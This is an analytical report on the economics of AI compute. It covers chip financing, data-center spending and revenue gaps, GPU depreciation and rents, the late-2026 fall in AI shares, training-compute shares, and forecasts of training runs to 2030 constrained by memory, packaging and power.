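Anthropic gets most of its compute through long-term contracts. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because partners such as Amazon and Microsoft buy and install the equipment. Tully reports that Anthropic has started buying some chips itself, which will take a lot more cash.

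It cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts. That share, $441 billion, equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

Headline contract values can overstate what a developer has to pay. Anthropic's agreement to use SpaceX's Colossus clusters costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. But either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

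### Chipmakers that pay their customers

Chipmakers also finance their own buyers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. At the same time, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips. A month earlier, AMD had given OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough chips and met other conditions.

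These deals can be very cheap for the chipmaker. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, chips that sell for $10 billion cost $2.5 billion to make. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gets its cash back and has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for a $10 billion stake. But such a sale is weak evidence of demand, because Nvidia supplied the money. And if the customer fails, Nvidia loses both the value of its stake and a source of future sales.

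Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers came to $540 billion in November 2026, according to Shilov. Supply commitments made up $390 billion, and customer commitments the remaining $150 billion or so. A chipmaker can commit money to a customer without buying shares in it. In 2025, for example, Nvidia promised to pay through 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others.

The supply commitments grew by 40% in three months, from $279 billion in August. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes the August total mainly to long-term contracts for memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia has since separately announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the small boards on which chips sit. A supplier can more easily justify a new production line when it has a guaranteed buyer.

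Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production at the October quarter's cost of sales, which was about $29 billion. If costs grew 75% a year, in line with Nvidia's sales forecast, the commitments would cover a little less than two years. They are therefore reasonable if growth continues, but if sales stopped growing, Nvidia would have to pay for parts long before it needed them.

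### How much revenue would repay one year's spending?

The calculation starts with TrendForce's forecast of $957 billion for the nine largest buyers in 2026. It makes four assumptions:

- Servers and other short-lived equipment account for 60% of the money, as in Alphabet's plans. The other 40% goes into buildings and networks that last 20 years.
- The equipment lasts three, four or six years.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year.
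- After paying for everything except the hardware and buildings, companies keep 50% or 70% of AI revenue.

To repay a dollar over L years at a return of r, a company must earn the same amount each year:

**yearly payment = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)**

To earn a 10% return, companies must recover 32 cents a year for each dollar spent on equipment that lasts four years, and 12 cents a year for each dollar spent on buildings that last 20. That comes to $181 billion a year for equipment and $45 billion for buildings, or $226 billion in total. If half of revenue is available to cover this, annual revenue has to be $452 billion.

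| Equipment life | Yearly revenue needed, 50% margin | Yearly revenue needed, 70% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $552 billion | $394 billion |
| 4 years | $452 billion | $323 billion |
| 6 years | $354 billion | $253 billion |

The lower margin is probably more realistic. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter, and its adjusted operating profit was 10% of revenue over the half-year. So about 58 cents of each dollar went to compute or profit, and that has to cover electricity and data center staff. If investors accepted no return, the middle estimate would fall from $452 billion to $325 billion.

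OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $107 billion a year is about a quarter of the middle estimate. The real gap is smaller, because other companies sell AI services, Meta uses AI to sell advertising, and some of the capital expenditure isn't for AI. The companies don't publish enough to show how much smaller. Adding all cloud revenue would not solve this, because it would count some money twice, once when customers pay OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays Microsoft.

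Each year's spending requires additional revenue. If total spending rises 60% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, that year's purchases will require another $724 billion in annual revenue, for a total of nearly $1.2 trillion. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in a little more than two years. By then, revenue would also have to cover purchases made in 2028.

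### How quickly do chips lose their value?

When a company buys a server, it deducts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the machine. This is called depreciation. In 2025, Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI.

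The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the equipment's true useful life is two or three years and that the companies are overstating their profits. Depreciating the $574 billion of equipment in the example over six years would create an expense of $96 billion a year, compared with $191 billion a year over three.

Nvidia argues that customers still pay to rent its older chips, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*. Rental prices from late May 2026 support this. The H200, which is about as fast as the H100, rented for about $4 an hour, while the newer B200 cost $6.11. The H200 earned about two-thirds as much as the B200 with only 40% of the computing power, although these prices come from different sources.

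Both sides could be right, because a chip can stay useful for six years and still earn most of its money early. The price-performance of Nvidia's chips has improved about 1.38× a year. If the rent of an old chip fell 28% a year to match, the chip would earn 72% of its six-year income in the first three years. Spreading its cost evenly over six years would charge only half the cost to those three years, so reported profits would be too high at first and too low later. Electricity costs would not force the owner to switch the chip off, because at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B200 and its share of the site use about 17 cents of electricity an hour.

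Actual rents have been much less orderly:

| Period in 2026 | What customers rented | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks to May 29 | H200, by the hour | about $7 to $4 |
| May 30 to June 21 | B200, by the hour | $6.11 to $4.22 |
| November 8 to 24 | B200, by the hour | down 8.8% |
| November | Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | about $15 to $10–12 per chip-hour |
| Several weeks to December 1 | Some top Nvidia chips, on multiyear contracts | down 30–40% |

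The first two rows come from 智通财经's *GPU租赁价短期承压、交付周期拉长至15个月，英伟达是否被市场严重误读了？* (2026), and the others from 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026). Before its November cut, SpaceX was charging far more than the June market price, so rents probably rose steeply between June and the cut. Swings like these reflect temporary shortages and surpluses more than the aging of the chips.

Rental prices strongly affect how quickly a data center's owner can recover its cost. At late-2025 prices, a data center cost about $88,000 per B200 chip. Renting out the chip every hour of the year would recover that in about two and a half years at $4.22 an hour, or about one year at $10. Staff, interest and unrented hours would lengthen both periods.

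财联社 attributes the November drop to a new US export-control order, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, which reduced demand. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said that rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Burry expects further falls. The investment bank Mizuho earlier estimated that a 4–13% drop in Nvidia's own selling prices could reduce its fiscal 2029 earnings per share by about 6–18%.

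### Is it a bubble?

The case for a bubble begins with the revenue gap. Investors have priced shares on the assumption that it will close. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic would require $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50%. In early December the market valued the company at $1.4 trillion.

Much of the demand also depends on a few companies that are short of cash. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. With revenue of about $35 billion, it is spending well over $2 for every dollar it earns. If OpenAI could not raise more money, its suppliers, including Microsoft, would lose orders and buy less from Nvidia.

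Some buyers appear to have ordered too much hardware. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said AI startups were quietly looking for others to take over their servers. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has handed chips back.

The boom has paying customers, and most of the companies behind it are rich. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and in mid-October it still had most of the money it had ever raised. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year. Chips also haven't been sitting in warehouses for long, and in June customers were waiting 15 months for delivery.

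Shortages may also keep the industry from building too fast. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the limits on construction healthy because they could make the boom last longer.

The reply is convincing for Microsoft and reasonably convincing for Anthropic, but weak for OpenAI and the neoclouds, whose plans need outside money every year. A loss of confidence could cut off that money even if demand for AI kept growing. After a crash, lenders or stronger companies would take over the chips, and developers who still had money could rent them for less.

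### The fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6, 2026. The first big drops came at the end of the month, after companies reported their results. Alphabet's stock fell 13% on October 29, its worst day ever, and Intel's fell 29% the next day (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). AI spending was not the only cause. Alphabet's search advertising had slowed, and Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because AI demand had made memory expensive.

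The largest fall came on November 5, two days after midterm voters backed limits on data centers and gave the Democrats a sweeping victory. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes heavy losses among makers of chips and networking equipment. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving the Nasdaq about 12% below its record.

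Reuters attributes the fall to fears that the election result would delay construction, on top of existing worries about financing and returns. During the day, Nvidia was down 9%, CoreWeave 12% and AMD 15%, while Amazon and Alphabet were down only 2–2.5%. Investors seem to have been more worried about companies that sell or rent out the hardware than about those with other large businesses. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

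Anthropic's shares also fell after their November debut. Dina reports that the company listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and had lost about $100 billion of that by early December.

None of the largest buyers had announced a cut in its spending plans by then. Kitson's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all indicated with their October results that they would keep investing. Those statements came before the worst of the fall, and the companies will not report again until early 2027. Nvidia reported afterward, on November 17, and raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) also reports that Moody's kept Nvidia's credit rating but lowered its outlook from positive to stable.

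Companies have shown caution in smaller ways. Microsoft is supervising some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale more closely, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. OpenAI is trying to raise less money but has not cut its spending. Two investors told the Financial Times that unless sentiment improves soon, the company may have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it is now seeking.

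## How much of the new hardware goes into training?

Only a small part of a leading developer's computing power goes into the final training runs that produce its released models. In 2024, about 7% of OpenAI's spending on compute went to these runs. The rest went to experiments, data generation and serving customers. New chips can go to these other uses too, so a developer can double its chips without making its largest training run bigger.

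### How many chips the leading developers can use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers have for research, training and inference combined. The figures below are in H100-equivalents and come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
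|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The 2025 figures add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at roughly 16 million, so the five had about 38% of it. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and models for images, video and science.

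Epoch AI bases its OpenAI estimate on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It assumes that each year's new capacity contained the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling up to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It divides the power by what each type of chip and its server need, then converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gives nearly the same result for 2025 (1.64 million H100-equivalents) but a higher one for 2024 (506,000).

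For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to estimate how Google divides its own chips. About half of Google's AI computing power serves its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's Gemini models. The calculation is:

**3.42 million working H100-equivalents × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million**

The 35% and 57% are DeepMind's assumed shares of the cloud half and the internal half, and both involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's chips are used for frontier AI, an assumption it calls "vibe-sy." The Anthropic figure relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity. The figure is at least plausible, since one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because the company has published the number of chips in its main data centers.

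A developer that owns chips may rent them out instead of training with them. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centers, but it had rented all of the first one to Anthropic. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs starting in October.

### Where OpenAI's money went

The clearest evidence on how a developer divides its chips comes from OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI reconstructed the 2024 figures from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The 2025 figures come from the documentation for the newer estimates.

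| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5.0 billion (74%) | about $8 billion (50%) |
| Final training runs, included above | about $0.5 billion (7%) | unknown |
| Inference for customers | $1.8 billion (26%) | about $8 billion (50%) |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

Total spending grew 2.4-fold, but spending on research and development grew only about 1.6-fold. Two-thirds of the extra money went to inference. The 2024 column includes projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Neither column includes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

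Final training runs also accounted for a small share of compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their costs before going public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the compute of each model the companies had released, converted it into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. Final runs came to 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

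The rest of the research budget pays for testing methods at different scales, generating training data, and training models the company never releases. A large run can occupy a cluster for months, so developers want to know beforehand that the method will work. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2% when its video models are excluded.

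These are shares of money. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 40% utilization, while everything else reached 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

A single training run can also occupy a larger share of a fleet while it lasts than a yearly average shows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so the run may have used a third of the chips while it lasted.

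### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had many more chips in 2025 than in 2024, yet it chose to train GPT-5 (August 2025) with less compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to better returns from post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more useful. In an example from Epoch AI, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without the new methods. With them, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance. The tenfold saving is rough and varies by benchmark.

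Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Each post-training experiment requires more compute on a larger model, and OpenAI also needed suitable tasks and data, which take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to hundreds of millions of users, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

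The size of OpenAI's fleet was another obstacle. Each earlier GPT model was trained with about 100 times the compute of the last, and continuing that pattern would have required more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Even a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 325,000 H100s at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. That was 84% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2024, but only 19% a year later. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You gives a lower estimate, that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and calls that "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

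The saving in pretraining compute was bound to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

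### The largest runs of 2026

That prediction was correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described the model's training run as its largest, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

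OpenAI's announcement did not include the FLOP, the length of the run or the precision. The table shows what 100,000 GB200s could do under different assumptions.

| Length | Utilization | Precision | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 16-bit | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 40% | 16-bit | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 40% | 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | 40% | 8-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

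The first row is probably too low. A similar calculation for GPT-4.5, with 63,000 H100s running for 120 days at 16-bit precision, gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI is unlikely to have called such a small increase a generational leap. A reasonable central guess for Astra is around 10²⁷ FLOP, which could be off by perhaps a factor of three either way.

If the compute used in the largest training runs had grown fourfold each year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra could have matched this only with a long run at low precision, and was probably below it. The largest runs are growing again, but public evidence doesn't show that they have returned to the earlier trend.

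Other developers may have trained something larger without disclosing it, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is an average over several years, so it doesn't show whether the latest runs kept that pace.

OpenAI had enough hardware for a training run on the trend line. Reaching 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 810,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, or 47% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, or 15% of that fleet, which was still growing. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, the cluster for OpenAI's largest run grew about fourfold, while the company's whole fleet grew roughly ninefold or more.

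Safety rules can also keep chips out of training. OpenAI's safety framework requires a pause in development when a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and Astra was the first to reach it. Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI therefore held back its largest planned run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said 400,000 GPUs are planned for what follows Astra. If they are also Blackwell chips, a 90-day run on all of them would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision, close to the trend for the end of 2026.

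### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say which chips are training a model. About four in five of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning generated the model's attempts, which is the same work as answering a customer. An accountant could count these as training chips because they help produce the model, even though an engineer would set them up for inference.

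FLOP totals understate how much hardware reinforcement learning needs. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% utilization in pretraining but at most 20% in reinforcement learning. Suppose a run splits its chip time equally between the two, with 40% utilization in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then uses half the chip time but accounts for only a fifth of the FLOP. Average utilization is 25%, so a 90-day Astra run of this kind would total 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision instead of 8 × 10²⁶.

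Other kinds of inference can also contribute to a new model. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the smaller model's compute total should include the compute used to train the larger one. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Running those models took inference compute, though no customer saw the output.

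Chips that are better at inference can therefore speed up training. If four-fifths of a reinforcement-learning job is generation, and a new chip is 3 times as fast at generation but 1.5 times as fast at everything else, the whole job becomes 2.5 times as fast:

**1 / (0.8/3 + 0.2/1.5) = 2.5**

Pretraining on the same chip would be only 1.5 times as fast. The gain measured so far is smaller, with Rubin 1.4 times as fast as the GB300 in MLPerf's reinforcement-learning test. Training benefits less from a new chip's faster responses than a customer-facing service does, because a training system can usually generate many attempts at once and accept a slower speed for each.

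### Moving a fixed fleet from 20% to 40%

A developer with one million H100-equivalents might use 50% to serve customers, 20% for a final training run and 30% for other research. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the final run would get 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the developer raised the final run's share to 40% without buying any chips, the run would get 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table compares this with a year of hardware growth, using the rates that Epoch AI found for the largest training runs. Training time stays the same in every row.

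| Change | Effect on the final run |
|---|---|
| Share of the fleet rises from 20% to 40% | 2.0× |
| One year of faster chips | 1.41× |
| One year of adding chips | 1.69× |
| One year of both | 2.4× |
| One year of both, while the share falls from 20% to 10% | 1.2× |

Doubling the share of the fleet used for one training run raises the run's compute as much as about ten months of combined hardware growth, or two years of faster chips alone. For a company expanding as fast as OpenAI did in 2025, when its fleet grew 4.5-fold, hardware growth would match that gain in less than six months. Doubling the share is also hard to repeat, because using the whole fleet for one run would give only five times the original compute, or less than two years of hardware growth at the rates in the table.

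The larger run also takes compute from the developer's other research, which falls from 30% of the fleet to 10% if the developer keeps serving the same customers. That research produces methods that reduce the compute needed for the next model. If methods normally become three times as efficient each year, doubling the training compute gives about the same gain as eight months of that progress. If cutting back on research delays better methods by more than eight months, the developer would do better to keep the smaller run.

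## How far can training compute grow by 2030?

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run in September 2030 will use about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 250 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. If runs stop getting longer and spending grows more slowly, that run will use about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Factories can probably make enough chips for the larger run, but it would also need about 9 gigawatts of power and $260 billion.

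### Building a projection

A forecaster can simply extend a past trend, but separate assumptions are easier to check later. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, multiplied five of them for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress:

**largest run = world computing power × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × utilization × time**

For a run ending in February 2026, Dean assumed that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents, that the leading developer would control 9% of them, and that it would use 40% of its share for the run. Those 648,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months at 30% utilization.

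Other forecasters multiply spending by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Either way, small errors compound. If a forecaster multiplies four growth rates and each is 10% too high, the projection will be 4.6 times too high after four years.

### Four forecasts

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. It estimated the compute required from biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, and got a median date of 2052. It assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years. It also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Under these assumptions, the most expensive run would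 use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, started from the fourfold trend, which leads to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It then estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
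| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for AI supercomputers. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit precision and need 9 GW of power. Its hardware would cost $200 billion, and the buildings would add about $90 billion. At 40% utilization for nine months, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies extend past trends and rely partly on Epoch AI's data.

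Dean's forecast ends in 2027. Dean expects the world's computing power to grow 2.25× a year to 100 million H100-equivalents, and the largest training run to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027.

### How the forecasts have done

Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. With that figure and others from earlier sections, it is possible to check each forecast:

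| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Epoch AI: largest run by September 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Dean: largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶, seven months later |
| Dean: world computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 18 million sold, 16 million working |
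| Dean: leading developer's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Pilz and colleagues: largest system, June 2026 | 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 MW | about 1 million, 946 MW (Colossus 2, September) |

Cotra's figure for 2025 was close partly because two errors canceled out. Grok 4 cost roughly $390 million by the estimate given earlier, not the $1 billion Cotra had assumed, but each dollar bought about three times as much compute as forecast.

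2052 now looks much too late, mainly because algorithmic progress seems to have been faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200% a year. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median date moved to 2030.

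Dean was almost exactly right about chips and money but wrong about how developers would use them. Dean assumed a share of 40%, but a run of Astra's size would have taken only about 9% of the leading developer's chip-time in Dean's calculation. OpenAI's final training runs took a similar share of its compute spending in 2024, at 7%. Forecasts of the total supply of computing power have been much more reliable than forecasts of the largest run.

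Astra fits Epoch AI's projection, which started from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But Grok 4 had used about three times the compute projected for its date, so the record has since grown slowly, by 1.9-fold in 14 months, or 1.7× a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and some closed models may be larger than Astra. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used 10²⁷ FLOP or a little more.

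### High-bandwidth memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many accelerators companies can make. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the gap between demand and supply was the most significant in 25 years.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the world's supply of chip components the four largest chip designers used in 2025. They probably left some memory for other buyers, but so little that the estimates include a 5% chance that their demand for memory exceeded the supply.

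New memory factories take years to build. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory through 2026. Much of the increase in supply in 2024 came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which is quicker than building a factory but leaves less memory for phones, cars and game consoles.

Forecasts of annual growth in memory production range from 45% (an analyst firm cited by Epoch AI) to 65% (Dean). Dean also expects each unit of chip area to become 1.35 times as fast every year. At these rates, the total computing power of chips made each year would grow 2.0 to 2.2× a year. New computing power has actually grown a little faster, by about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Memory has made chips scarcer and more expensive, but it has not yet slowed growth below the forecasts.

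### Packaging and TSMC's factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory stacks into one unit. Its main packaging process, CoWoS, was the best-known bottleneck in 2023 and 2024.

TSMC has been able to expand packaging quickly. It expected its capacity to grow from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to 34,000 a month in December 2024, and it planned to expand by a further 60% a year through 2026. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips.) Dean expected supplies of packaging and memory to be equally tight through 2027. *AI Chip Components* finds almost no chance that the four designers' demand for packaging exceeded supply in 2025, so packaging was probably less of a problem than memory that year.

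The factories that make the processors themselves expand much more slowly. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer production to grow 5–20% a year.

This slow growth hasn't mattered much so far, because AI chips started from a small share of TSMC's output. Dean estimates AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and could use up to 40% by 2027. After that, TSMC would have less capacity to shift from other products, and Dean expects growth in AI chip production to slow from 65% to about 25% a year. With better chips, computing power from new production would still grow about 1.7× a year.

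AI companies could delay this slowdown by outbidding other customers. A single buyer can take most of TSMC's most advanced output, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90%. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC made only AI chips on its leading lines, the largest possible training run would be about ten times bigger.

Even with the slowdown, there would be enough chips for fourfold growth. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 60 million made that year. If production then grows 1.7× a year, the total will be almost 600 million by September 2030. A training run of 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting almost nine months would need about 27 million of them, less than 5% of the total.

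### Electricity and construction

Both Epoch AI's 2024 study and Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main limit. A developer can order chips a year or two ahead, but some of the equipment that delivers electricity takes much longer:

| What a site may need | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Transformers | up to 2 years in 2024, more than 3 in 2026 |
| Power station above 3 GW | about 5 years |
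| Grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years |
| Transmission line | about 10 years |

Based on these figures, a 9 GW site would be very hard to finish by 2030 unless the developer had already started or could build its own gas plants. The 2026 figure for transformers comes from Galileo Research's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), and the rest come from Epoch AI's study.

Companies have added power much faster than Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 study projected that US data centers would have about 30 GW available for AI in 2030. One company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for training, which would give the largest run about 8 GW. But by late 2025, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW of capacity. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so its share of that capacity was probably above 20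 GW.

Very little of that power went to any one training run. Astra's 100,000 chips would have needed around 240 megawatts, or about 1% of US capacity. A developer could support much larger runs for a while by using more of its existing sites. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which also suggests there will be enough power for larger runs.

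The total supply of power is more worrying. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but their actual capacity was about twice that. The 600 million H100-equivalents projected for 2030 would need more than 200 GW, even with Dean's low figures for power use and a 30% yearly improvement in efficiency. The property company JLL expects all the world's data centers, including those that do no AI work, to have 200 GW by then. Unless construction speeds up, power will limit the industry before chip production does.

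Developers can solve part of the power problem with money. Epoch AI estimated that even if they paid for their own power plants, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But they cannot easily buy permits or local support, and American voters backed limits on data centers in November 2026.

### Money and the choice to spend it

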